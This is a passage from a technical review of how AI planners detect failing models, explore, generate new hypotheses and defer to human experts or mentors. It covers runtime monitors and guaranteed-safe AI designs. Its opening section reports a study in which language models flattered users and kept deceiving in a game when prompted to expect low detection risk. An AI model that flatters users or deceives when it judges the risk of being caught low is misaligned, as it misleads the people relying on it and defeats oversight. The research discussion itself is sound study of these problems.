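In February 2026, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, used this theory to explain why language models flatter users, state falsehoods and deceive. For flattery, they imagine an agent that can either agree with a mistaken user or correct the mistake. The agent assumes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. It therefore can't consider the possibility that both usually win approval. If it agrees a fraction s of the time, the value of θ that best fits its data is

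θ = s × (the true approval rate for agreeing) + (1 − s) × (1 − the true approval rate for correcting)

Suppose the true approval rates are 60% for agreeing and 80% for correcting. An agent that always agrees sets θ to 0.6 and infers that corrections would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects sets θ to 0.2 and keeps correcting. The agent that always agrees correctly predicts its own approval rate, so no predictive check on its data can reveal the mistake.

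In this case the planner needs both occasional exploration and a predictive check. If the agent corrected users 10% of the time, θ would be 0.56 and the agent would still prefer to agree. But it would expect users to approve of 44% of its corrections and see them approve of 80%, and a predictive check would catch the difference.

Xu and colleagues prove that such an agent is sure to become honest only if corrections win approval more than half the time and agreement wins it less than half the time. They tested six language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano, in a game with 100 combinations of approval rates. The models mostly behaved as predicted. They were honest where the proof guarantees honesty, could get stuck in either behaviour when both rates were high, and often switched when both were low. But repeating whatever just won approval and switching after a failure would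 produce much the same pattern, so the game is weak evidence that the models held the false belief the theory describes.

Another game offered 10 points for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for getting caught, so deception had the higher expected score only if the chance of getting caught was below 45%. The researchers prompted the models to believe that this chance was very low or very high. Models with the low estimate kept deceiving even when they were almost certain to get caught, and those with the high estimate stayed honest even when there was no risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on an agent's built-in beliefs than on its rewards. But the prompts supplied those beliefs, so the models may simply have been following instructions. Such traps are mathematically possible, but the experiments do not show that they cause flattery or deception in ordinary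 use.

The proposed remedy is to build in pessimistic beliefs that evidence cannot change. This might help prevent deception, but it would be a poor general rule for a planner that needs to discover its own mistakes.

### Paying for exploration

A planner can reserve part of its budget for regions that its current models give it no reason to visit. In Cang's task, 6 random measurements out of 24 would have a 35% chance of reaching the peak region, and 12 would have a 58% chance. Interval bisection, a simple space-filling design that spreads measurements out so that no large gap remains, reached it in 30 of 32 trials with 12 measurements. Cang recommends exploring this way early, then concentrating on any anomaly, because late discoveries left no time for follow-up.

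Half the budget is a lot to use if there turns out to be no peak, and the number of measurements needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. Fifteen evenly spaced measurements are enough to hit any feature that covers 7% of one input's range. If the feature covers 7% of the range of each of three inputs, guaranteeing a hit takes 15³, or 3,375, measurements. Novelty-seeking, which also spreads observations out, did worse than random choice in Dubova and colleagues' simulation because it collected too many atypical observations. Space-filling seems better for finding a narrow, unexpected feature when there are few inputs, and random sampling seems better for predicting typical cases when there are many.

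Telling a language model to explore may not work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents explored too little in trial runs. Even after they were asked to spend a minimum amount of time exploring, they committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. A program that controls the experiments could enforce the exploration reserve instead. It could also switch to exploration whenever the leading models differ by less than the measurement noise, as GPT-6.1-Sol's leading models usually did.

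Exploration also produces more false alarms, so the planner must save some of its budget for repeating surprising measurements. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found that language models struggle with this balance. Three of the five they tested spent most of their budget re-testing candidates. Another trusted single readings too readily on one task, where all five made worse final choices than a simple scripted strategy.

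Some experiments are too dangerous or expensive to run just in case. Sowing 20 seeds at 30 °C would cost the seed planner 2 dollars, but trying an unusual setting in a chemical plant could cause an explosion. Other experiments are impossible to run. In one of Ji and colleagues' simulated ecosystems, a language model revised its equations until their error on its own data had fallen by 76%. The new equations failed badly for starting populations larger than any the model could set up, so no exploration rule could have led it to the data that would expose the failure.

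## Can a system extend its own model set once it notices the gap?

When none of a planner's models can explain its data, it needs a better one. Several recent systems get one from a language model or from a list their designers prepared. This can work very well, but only for hypotheses that the language model can generate or the list contains.

### Asking a language model for new equations

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent uses a language model (GPT-5.6-Luna in the main experiments) only to propose new models. Ordinary numerical programs do everything else. One of its tests, ChemBench, consists of 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The speed of each reaction can depend on temperature, acidity, the amount of enzyme and the concentrations of four other substances.

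The program starts with nine standard rate laws, up to 12 suggestions from the language model and three measurements. It then repeats these steps until it has made 22 more measurements:

1. It fits the adjustable values in every law and gives each law a weight proportional to e^(−BIC ÷ 2). A law whose BIC is 10 points worse than another's gets about 1/148 of its weight.
2. It looks for the inputs at which the weighted laws disagree most, and measures the reaction speed there.
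3. It runs a predictive check on the law with the highest weight.
4. If the error is too large, it asks the language model for six new laws, fits them to all the data so far and recalculates the weights.
5. It keeps the 24 highest-scoring laws, or only six if one law has more than 90% of the weight and typically fits to within 5%.

The request in step 4 includes the data, the laws already tried and how badly each one fits. It also lists the inputs most closely related to the best law's errors. If the errors grow with temperature, for example, the law probably needs a temperature factor. The language model can return only formulas built from the seven inputs, arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and square roots.

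In one run, the true law combined Michaelis–Menten kinetics with an inhibitor and a temperature effect. After six measurements, the program added five new laws. After eight, one law fitted well and had over 90% of the weight, so the program cut its list from 14 laws to six. The weight was that high only because the program had so little data. By the fifteenth measurement, the best law no longer fitted, and the program requested new laws again. Three of these replaced older laws, and the prediction error fell sharply once one of them had the most weight.

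### When the program decides to ask

The trigger depends on the relative error of the best law in each experiment:

r = |observed − predicted| ÷ max(|observed|, c)

Here c is a small constant that keeps the ratio from becoming very large when the observed value is close to zero. The program takes the median of r over the experiments so far. If the median is above a threshold and the program hasn't reached its request limit, it requests new laws.

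In the basic version, the program uses its best law to predict the newest result before fitting the law to that result. In the ChemBench runs, it instead used the errors from its previous fit, so a surprising result could take effect one experiment late.

Using the median error prevents a single bad measurement from triggering a request, but it also prevents a single important one from doing so. Suppose 24 measurements fit to within 2% and the twenty-fifth lands on a narrow peak like the one in Cang's experiment. Even if the prediction for that peak is wrong by a factor of ten, the median error stays below 2% and the program makes no request. It makes one only if more than half the results fit badly. Murphy acknowledges that the median can delay expansion after one informative failure.

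The threshold also has to suit the amount of noise. ChemBench adds only 1% noise to each measurement. With batches of 20 seeds, the seed planner's predictions would typically be off by about 17% even if it used the true germination rate of 0.35, so a 5% threshold would keep triggering requests when nothing was wrong. Unlike the betting tests, this trigger has no guaranteed limit on false alarms, but that is a fairly minor fault here because a false alarm leads only to a request and some computing. Missing a real failure is worse, and running a betting test alongside the median would help prevent that.

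### How much the new laws helped

A run passes ChemBench if the root-mean-square error of its final law, measured on a logarithmic scale, is below 0.05 in conditions the program has not tried. For fast reactions, this means the predictions are typically within about 5%. After 25 measurements, Murphy's program passed 78.4% of its 171 runs. LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier system that combines a language model with a search over formulas, passed 15.8%. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the earlier system did not start with the nine standard laws.

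A more useful comparison is with a version of the same program limited to those nine laws. Both versions passed every run on the nine reactions whose true law was on the list. On the other 48, access to the language model raised the pass rate after 15 measurements by about 40 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 28 to 51).

This is strong evidence that new hypotheses helped. It doesn't show how much the program gained by noticing a gap and asking again, because the language model had also provided as many as 12 suggestions at the start. Testing a version with those first suggestions but no later requests would separate the two effects.

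Choosing experiments by disagreement also worked well here. On 12 of the reactions, its error after 15 measurements was about a third of the error from choosing experiments at random. The language model's suggestions probably helped by making it rarer for every law in the set to be far from the truth.

Passing the test does not require finding the true law. For the reaction with an inhibitor and a temperature effect, the program's law after 15 measurements was the true one multiplied by three unnecessary factors, and it passed. It failed on a simpler reaction that follows "fractal kinetics", where the speed is

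kEC^α

and keeps rising as the concentration C increases. The program chose

kEC^n ÷ (K^n + C^n)

which levels off at high concentrations. Its error was 0.115, more than twice the limit, while LLM-AutoSciLab passed with an error of 0.018. At concentrations well below K the two formulas have almost the same shape, so the wrong one may have fitted most of the data well enough to avoid triggering a request.

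### Adding hidden quantities

The other two tests involve processes that the program cannot observe directly. GlucoseBench simulates 30 people with type 1 diabetes. In each six-hour episode, the program receives noisy readings of glucose and insulin. After two episodes, it chooses the meals and insulin doses for four more. It starts with four simple models of how food and insulin move through the body.

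For one patient, the program adopted a new model after the third episode. The new model added two hidden quantities to the old one's four, to represent a delay in insulin's effect and a lag in the glucose sensor. One of the starting models already included a delayed sensor, so the new model partly recombined what the program had. Across all 30 patients, the program predicted glucose better than the methods it was compared with, but on insulin it only tied with two simpler ones.

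The program also became very confident in a single model, giving it 99.81% of the weight after six episodes with one simulated patient. The simulator has 13 hidden quantities and the language model could propose at most six, so that model was certainly incomplete, though its predictions may still have been good enough.

Giving a hidden quantity a name such as "insulin memory" doesn't show that it corresponds to anything in the body, as Murphy notes. A better test is whether models with the new quantity predict later experiments that the old models can't, however their adjustable values are set. The program's check after an expansion is weaker because it tests the new models on data it has just fitted them to. Murphy similarly suggests either fixing the language model's ranges for adjustable values before seeing the results or judging them only on later data.

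NeuronBench uses six simulated neurons, each with one mechanism added to the standard ones. Its main comparison switched off later requests for new mechanisms, so it doesn't measure whether asking again helps. NeuronBench does show a limit of this kind of expansion. The language model could propose new mechanisms but could not change whether the models allowed for random behaviour in the neuron's ion channels. Models that allowed for this randomness had 20–30% of the error of models that did not. In a separate example, the calculation that ignored it gave high confidence to the wrong one of two mechanisms. More proposals won't correct a false assumption if every model shares it and the proposer can't change it.

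### Monitors that add a missing possibility

Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, studied an agent that receives new possibilities from a set of monitors. The task, taken from child psychology, uses a "blicket detector" that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has up to 75 actions to work out which of five objects are blickets. Its instructions mention only two kinds of rule, one that requires all the blickets to be present and one that requires at least one.

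In the main condition, the detector first responds to objects A and B together. After a set number of activations, usually three, it switches to a different rule without warning. The instructions don't mention rule changes.

One version of the agent was Sonnet 4.5 alone. Another followed a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses and verify the answer. A third added four monitors to this plan. For each monitor, a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, rated from 0 to 10 how strongly recent evidence suggested a particular kind of surprise, such as a reliable rule that had stopped working. At a score of 6 or more, the system could add a stage to the plan with instructions for investigating. It also sent the agent a message, for example that the rule appeared to have changed.

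The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the main conditions.

| Condition | Sonnet alone | With plan | With plan and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changes to C alone, all trials | 87 | 77 | 89 |
| The same, only trials where the rule had changed | 85 | 75 | 89 |
| Rule changes to C, D and E together, all trials | 70 | 68 | 90 |
| The same, only trials where the rule had changed | 59 | 66 | 89 |
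| Correct objects work only 70% of the time | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Order of placement matters | 20 | not tested | 30 |

The monitors helped most when the new rule was hard to find. Alderete and colleagues, however, credit the plan with 94% of the improvement in reasoning, and the monitors with stopping the agent from answering too early. They base this on the trials in which the agent activated the detector at least once after the switch, where the three versions scored 73%, 94% and 95% with the harder rule.

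However, they adopted this measure only after seeing premature answers in an early run. The measure also excludes any agent that saw A and B fail, never got the detector to light up again, and gave the old answer anyway. Preventing that mistake is a large part of a monitor's purpose. Across all trials in which the rule changed, the plan raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points and the monitors added another 23.

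An agent can also get a high total score by stopping early. In another run, the rule changed only after five activations. Unmonitored Sonnet scored 100% and the monitored version 84%, because unmonitored Sonnet nearly always answered before the rule changed.

The monitor for rule changes was fairly accurate. Across five datasets it fired 136 times after a change, and the agent found the new rule in 132 of those trials. The monitored agent never found the new rule when the monitor did not fire. But Sonnet alone often adapted to the change too, so a monitor is not necessary for detecting one.

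### Four expansions written in advance

The designers wrote all four possible expansions before the experiments began. Each gives the agent one possibility to consider: the standard rules may be insufficient, order may matter, the detector may be unreliable, or the rule may have changed. Alderete and colleagues concede that the system selects among these expansions and does not invent them.

A serious objection to calling the result invention is that people had already put the possibility of a changing rule into the system that contains the agent, even though the possibility was new to the agent. If the detector's behaviour had depended on the time of day, none of the three specific monitors would have described the problem. The message also contains much of the answer, since an agent that knows the rule has changed only has to find the new one.

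Alderete and colleagues discuss including every possibility in the plan from the start, but they prefer a small plan that grows when the evidence calls for it, partly because children seem to learn this way. That is reasonable, but they did not test the alternative. Adding one sentence to the original instructions to say that the rule may change might have worked just as well. They also revised both the task and the monitors over more than 11 runs, so the system may suit this task unusually well.

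A planner could keep a library of unusual hypotheses and open it only when a test fails, much as doctors don't consider every rare disease for every patient. The trials with an unreliable detector show that such a library isn't enough. The correct monitor fired in 77% of them, yet accuracy did not improve, because the agent had no good method for telling a blicket that sometimes fails from an object that never works. The designer would need to add both the hypothesis that the detector is unreliable and a way of counting successes over repeated tests.

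In the test where order mattered, the monitored agent got 30% right and Sonnet alone got 20%. With 30 trials each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison used four objects and was run after the main series of 1,085 trials. The researchers found the task either trivial or almost impossible, depending on the number of objects, so it may be a poor test of any agent.

### Treating guesses as guesses

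A language model's proposals are often plausible but wrong, so a system that adds them to its model as facts may act on them without checking. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HUME, a household robot system that marks each guess as unverified and plans how to check it.

The robot starts with a map of known rooms and objects and a list of actions with their conditions and effects. Suppose someone asks for a heated chicken burger, and the map contains no burger. A language model compares the request with the map and lists what is missing. It might propose that there is a burger in the fridge, that the burger is chicken, and that pressing a microwave button adds ten seconds of heating.

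Each guess comes with the conditions needed to check it. The robot has to be at the open fridge to see whether there is a burger, and it may have to pick the burger up to see what kind it is. The second guess depends on the first, because there is nothing to identify if there is no burger. Every guess begins as "unknown", and the planner produces a single sequence of ordinary actions and checks: go to the fridge, open it, check for a burger, pick it up, check that it is chicken. A model that interprets images and text judges the result of each check. If a guess is false, the language model proposes another, using a record of failed guesses to avoid repeating them.

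HUME looks for new hypotheses when its model offers no way to reach the goal, while the blicket monitors and Murphy's program respond to observations that don't fit. The two approaches detect different gaps. For example, a robot that wrongly believes there is a burger in the cupboard already has a plan, so it has no reason to propose a new hypothesis until it finds the cupboard empty.

Xiao and colleagues report that HUME could extend its knowledge and complete tasks both in simulation and on real robots. Most of its hypotheses are modest by the standards of scientific discovery, since they propose that a familiar kind of object is somewhere or has a familiar property. More importantly, HUME separates adding a hypothesis from accepting it as true.

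HUME does not apply this idea everywhere. If a hypothesis has no condition for checking it, the system treats it as true. The planner also plans only for the case where each check succeeds, and makes a new plan if one fails. This saves computation and does little harm when the robot opens the wrong fridge, but it would be risky if a wrong guess could lead to an action the robot can't undo.

### Estimating when new ideas have run out

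A system that can always ask for another proposal needs to know when asking has stopped being worthwhile. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next proposal is new ≈ (number of hypotheses proposed exactly once) ÷ (total number of proposals)

Suppose a language model makes 200 proposals, many of them repeats, and 12 hypotheses appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next proposal is new is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%.

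To see why this works, suppose we shuffle the 200 proposals. The last one is new only if it matches none of the other 199, so it must be one of the 12 that appear only once. Each proposal is equally likely to come last, so the chance is 12 in 200, or 6%. Strictly, this is the chance that the 200th proposal is new, but the chance for the 201st is almost the same. Because 12 is a small count, the true chance could plausibly be as low as 2% or as high as 10%.

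When 6% of proposals are new, the system needs about 17 proposals to get one new hypothesis, and more as fewer remain to be found. If only one new hypothesis in 50 fits better than the current best model, each improvement takes over 800 proposals. The system can compare the cost of those proposals with the cost of another experiment or an hour of an expert's time.

The estimate assumes that the proposals are independent answers to the same request. Murphy's program changes its request each time by adding new data and the laws it has already tried, and in Si's study of AI research ideas, the request also included the model's earlier ideas. A simpler measure in such cases is the share of the latest 50 proposals that are new. The system should restart the count after a surprising measurement, which may suggest ideas that the language model would not have had before.

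The estimate also depends on which proposals count as the same. If 7 of the 12 single proposals are rewordings of others, only 5 are left, and the estimate falls from 6% to 2.5%. Murphy's program removes only exact copies of a formula, so it would overestimate how many new ideas remain. A planner could instead fit each formula and compare the predictions across the whole range of possible experiments. Formulas whose predictions always differ by much less than the noise can count as one.

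### Why a better hypothesis may still exist

The Good–Turing estimate describes one source of proposals, not all possible hypotheses. Suppose a program can propose only a single germination rate for a seed packet, rounded to the nearest tenth. It has 11 possible answers and will probably have repeated all of them after 200 proposals, which makes the estimate zero. But if the packet contains a mixture of old and fresh seeds, the program can never propose the right hypothesis. Similarly, the blicket system can generate no new hypotheses after its four expansions, and the glucose program cannot reach a model with 13 hidden quantities, however many proposals it requests.

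A source may also be able to propose the right hypothesis, but only very rarely. If each proposal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the right one, 200 proposals have only about a 2% chance of including it, and the system would need about 6,900 for an even chance. Meanwhile, nearly all the proposals could repeat a few popular ideas.

A high estimate can mislead as well, since even a program that writes random formulas will almost never repeat itself. So a planner should track both whether proposals are new and whether they improve its predictions on later data. If they are new but never help, the planner may have reached what Ma and colleagues call library insufficiency. In that case, allowing new kinds of formula or a new variable is more promising than asking the same question again.

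A second source can help show what the first has missed. Suppose one language model proposes 40 different hypotheses, another proposes 30, and 10 appear on both lists. The first model found a third of the second model's hypotheses. If it also found a third of all the hypotheses worth listing, there are about 120, and the two lists together contain only 60. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again.

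The figure of 120 is probably too low. The method assumes that the two sources find ideas independently, but language models learn from much the same text and tend to propose the same ideas. This increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. Two language models could even produce identical lists that lack the right idea, so a planner whose models keep failing may do better to ask people, who have experience that the language models lack.

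## When should a planner hand the question to humans, and how?

A planner that cannot find a better model itself can stop relying on its models and ask people for new ones. This step is the handover. It takes someone's time and delays the decision, so the planner should ask only when

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the model set is inadequate, L is the loss from acting on an inadequate set, and c is the loss from asking, including any delay.

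### From costs to an alarm level

After 35 of 100 seeds have germinated, the seed planner favours the 0.5 model. If it uses that model to fill its order for 1,000 seedlings, it will spend 800 dollars when 286 would be enough, so the loss L is about 500 dollars. The planner doesn't know the true germination rate, but it can estimate L from the flexible rival model in its betting test. That model's estimate of the rate is 0.353, which gives almost the same loss.

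If a seed expert charges 50 dollars, the planner should ask once p, the probability that the set is inadequate, exceeds 50 ÷ 500, or 10%. Suppose p starts at 1%, which means odds of 1 to 99. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which are 11 times higher. So the betting test's M, which measures the evidence against the set, has to reach about 11.

| Cost of asking | Ask when p exceeds | M needed if p starts at 1% | Seeds sown by then |
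|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dollars | 0.4% | None | None |
| 50 dollars | 10% | 11 | About 100 |
| 250 dollars | 50% | 99 | About 150 |

An alarm level of 20 limits false alarms to 5%, but it doesn't account for the cost of a false alarm or a missed fault. The starting value of p matters just as much. If p starts at 30%, based on the planner's record on similar problems, the planner should pay the 50 dollars before it sows anything.

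When a mistake could be disastrous, this rule makes the planner ask almost constantly. If an error could cost $50 million and a question costs $500, the planner should ask whenever p exceeds 1 in 100,000. Few planners could collect enough evidence to justify a probability that low. Several formal schemes are designed to reduce the number of questions without letting the learner make a serious mistake.

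### Learners that can say "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning, in which a learner must either predict accurately or say "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is wrong by more than a set margin ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The learner sees the right answer each time it says "I don't know", but the number of times it does so must be limited.

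For a finite set of hypotheses and observations without noise, a simple algorithm meets these conditions:

1. Work out what every surviving hypothesis predicts.
2. If they all agree, give that prediction.
3. If they disagree, say "I don't know", look at the answer and remove every hypothesis that got it wrong.

Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner with N hypotheses outputs it at most N − 1 times. If no hypothesis remains, the truth was not in the set, and the planner has a clear reason to ask for a new hypothesis.

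The learner may never reach that point. In an example from Li and colleagues, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six hypotheses about who plays which part. Suppose Ann starts fights and nobody can stop them, so none of the six hypotheses is true.

On the first evening Ann and Bob come in. The hypotheses disagree, so the learner says "I don't know" and sees a fight. Two hypotheses survive, one in which Ann starts fights and one in which Bob does. In both, Cal prevents them. On the second evening Ann and Cal come in. Both hypotheses predict peace, so the learner confidently predicts it too. The prediction is wrong, but under the KWIK rules the learner sees the outcome only after saying "I don't know", so it doesn't find out.

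When outcomes are yes-or-no, this learner can never rule out all of its hypotheses. It tests them only when they disagree, and then some predict yes and others no, so at least one survives. It would have discovered the gap on the second evening if it had also checked its confident predictions. A planner that uses KWIK learning therefore still needs predictive checks.

The definition assumes that the truth is in the learner's set. If it isn't, the predictions may be wrong, but the limit on how often the learner can say "I don't know" still applies. A learner with the wrong set must therefore eventually stop asking.

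Noise makes learning slower. To estimate a germination rate to within ε, Li and colleagues' algorithm needs

(1 ÷ 2ε²) × ln(2 ÷ δ)

observations. For a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the planner would have to say "I don't know" for 738 seeds before making a prediction. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, dropped the assumption that the learner can represent the truth exactly. They found that learning can then be much slower, even on simple problems.

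### Letting a mentor act

Other schemes let the learner hand individual decisions to a person. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers just enough of its most probable models to cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of its mentor at random, according to its beliefs. It works out how well the mentor would do in that world. If the mentor would do better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the next action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also probably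 never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers did not know how to specify that event.

The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's way of acting are both in the agent's sets. Those sets can be large enough to contain every computable possibility, but then no computer can run the agent. With only three germination rates, pessimism would help the seed planner for a while. After 100 seeds, it would still consider the 0.2 model and sow 5,000 seeds, at a cost of 500 dollars instead of 800. After about 200 seeds, the planner would put more than 95% of its belief in the 0.5 model and make the expensive mistake. A betting test would have raised the alarm after about 115 seeds.

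*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies worlds with traps, which are states an agent can never recover from. Suppose one button earns a point every round and another ends all earnings forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can't learn by trial and error, because one wrong press is permanent. Kosoy's agent can instead delegate a press to an advisor and watch which button the advisor chooses.

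The agent takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor might take it too. This is safe because Kosoy assumes a "sane" advisor, who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent drops hypotheses that become very improbable, so it delegates less over time. If its planning horizon becomes 16 times as long, the limit on the number of delegations only doubles.

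Like the other schemes, Kosoy's makes the agent ask its mentor when its hypotheses disagree or when the mentor seems likely to do better. The proof assumes a finite set of hypotheses that includes the true one. If the true one is missing, all the hypotheses the agent hasn't ruled out might agree that a fatal button is safe. When they all make the same mistake, the agent may not ask.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general a learner must either keep asking its mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's way of acting comes from a class simple enough to learn, in which case the rate of questions can fall toward zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the positive result to worlds with infinitely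 many states, where the learner applies what it has learned in one state to similar ones. Learning how the mentor acts seems more realistic than having the true model of the world, since a person may follow simple safe habits in a complicated world. But a learner that copies those habits doesn't find out why its own models failed.

### What to do while waiting

A planner that has asked for help may still have to act before the answer comes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design for this situation. The AI system has a world model, a written safety specification and a verifier that uses the model to check whether the system's actions satisfy the specification. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, so the design also includes a runtime monitor that checks for signs that the model is inaccurate.

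If the monitor finds such signs, it can disable the main controller. A moving car isn't safe without a controller, so the design also needs a trustworthy backup that brings the car to a safe state. The backup enforces fewer rules and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings. It might only have to slow down and pull over, which requires knowing much less about other drivers than crossing a city does.

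The backup must not depend on whatever has just failed. If both controllers rely on the same camera, a dirty lens will make both fail. The system must also switch while the backup can still recover. One way is to look two steps ahead before each action and switch if the second step would take the car beyond what the backup can handle.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This helps because the safety guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. In their simplest calculation, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

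As a backup, the seed planner can sow 2,000 seeds now and decide on the rest when the expert replies, because every germination rate of 0.5 or less requires at least that many. In general, a good action to take while waiting would be right under many different models and leave the other options open.

### Objections to guaranteed safety

Critics doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough for such guarantees to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model, so such models must be possible. This last reply is weaker, because an AI's internal model may be accurate but impossible for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues concede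 that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity.

Runtime monitoring is useful even when the guarantee is real, although some critics think it should then be unnecessary. The proof only rules out actions that are unsafe according to the model, so the monitor checks for evidence that the model is wrong.

A more serious objection is that the approach suits closed, well-understood systems, although its supporters often justify it by citing the dangers of general-purpose AI. Supporters largely accept this limit. They don't expect to guarantee the safety of a chatbot, and point instead to electrical grids, supply chains and software. The method is still useful, but it helps least in unfamiliar conditions, where a planner is most likely to lack the right model.

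Critics have also asked for a working demonstration. The best-known attempt to build one is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme had planned to spend £18 million on specialised machine learning for this design. ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that it had cancelled this part because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that many of the capabilities would soon exist anyway.

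The money went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through such "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The plan still includes runtime monitoring, as part of the work on how people and AI systems cooperate. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and as of early December 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Success there would be valuable, but it would not answer critics' objection about open-ended settings, because they already expect formal proof to work best in software.

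### What a request should contain

"My models have failed, please help" gives an expert very little to work with. The seed planner could send something like this:

| Part of the request | What the planner reports |
|---|---|
| Where predictions failed, and by how much | The best model predicted 500 seedlings from 1,000 seeds, and 350 came up, which is 9.5 standard deviations too few |
| Assumptions all the models share | Every seed has the same chance of germinating, and the camera counts correctly |
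| What the planner has ruled out | Rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a faulty camera, which counted a test tray correctly |
| An experiment that might help | Sort the seeds by age and sow the groups separately |
| The decision that depends on the answer | How many seeds to sow for an order of 1,000 seedlings, with about 500 dollars at stake |

The size of the error helps the expert judge whether to look for a small correction or a different kind of explanation. Its location also helps, because if the failures came only from one shelf, the expert would think of light or water before age. Listing what the planner has ruled out saves the expert from proposing it again.

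The shared assumptions are probably the most useful part, because a missing hypothesis often contradicts one of them. They are also the hardest part to write. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that AI models of the world usually don't include their own operating assumptions and limits. A planner built on such a model could report a bad prediction but be unable to list the assumptions behind it. Designers can record the main assumptions in advance, and Ammann's plan includes tools that show people hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

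The planner could show the expert the failed predictions and ask for explanations before revealing its own hypotheses, because people who see a list tend to overlook what it omits. It should also ask an open question, since "Is the rate 0.3 or 0.4?" would not prompt anyone to mention that the packet contains two batches.

Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design* (2025) describes a related method for AI assistants, developed by Dylan Hadfield-Menell's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The assistant lists several goals the user might have, ranks them by probability and asks questions before acting. In the team's experiments, people often changed their goals during the conversation, and systems using the method tracked these changes. These results are good evidence for asking early. But the method is for finding out what a user wants, which the user can usually explain, whereas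 an expert may not know why the seeds failed.

### Whether people can supply what is missing

In robotics, people can supply a feature that a robot's model lacks. Bobu's confidence method lets a robot detect when a person's correction fits none of the features it knows, such as height above the table. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot then asks the person to teach it the missing feature.

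The person does this with "feature traces". To teach distance from the body, for example, they could start with the robot's cup close to their chest and guide it steadily away. The robot assumes that the feature is strongest at the start, weakest at the end and never increases in between, so a single trace through 50 positions teaches it how to order 1,225 pairs of them. The robot can also propose starting positions where its current estimates of the feature disagree.

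*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) tested this approach in a user study with a simulated robot arm. Robots that separately learned the missing feature generalized better to new situations than robots that learned the whole goal directly from raw positions. Asking people for the specific missing piece was more useful than asking for general feedback.

However, the person already knew what the robot was missing. The method assumes this, which is reasonable because the person has just corrected the robot and presumably had a reason. The method shows that people can pass on a concept they have, even without describing it in words, but someone facing an unexplained result in chemistry may have no such concept.

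Research systems provide some evidence from harder problems. FunSearch got a better result after its developers noticed a symmetry in one program's output. In the 2026 study of inflammatory disease, the researchers' own models predicted patients' responses somewhat better than Kosmos did. But people can also impose a mistaken restriction, like the one that held up the scientists in the virus-tail case.

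Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, argues that such systems will always need human judgement. Duraisamy says people can recognise which anomalies matter and can guide research when the standards for a good explanation are changing. Those are plausible strengths today. Duraisamy also appeals to people's "non-computational insight" and to Kurt Gödel's proof that formal systems of a certain kind cannot prove every truth. Gödel's proof doesn't show that people can escape the same limits, so it gives little reason to think the need is permanent.

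None of these studies tested the complete handover, in which a planner detects that its scientific models have failed, sends a request and then checks whether the reply predicts new data. A good experiment would send the same request to experts and to a second AI system. It could also leave out one part of the request at a time to find out which parts help.

### How asking can go wrong

A planner can always be safe by asking about everything. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) similarly notes that a system whose runtime monitor warns about every input is safe but performs badly.

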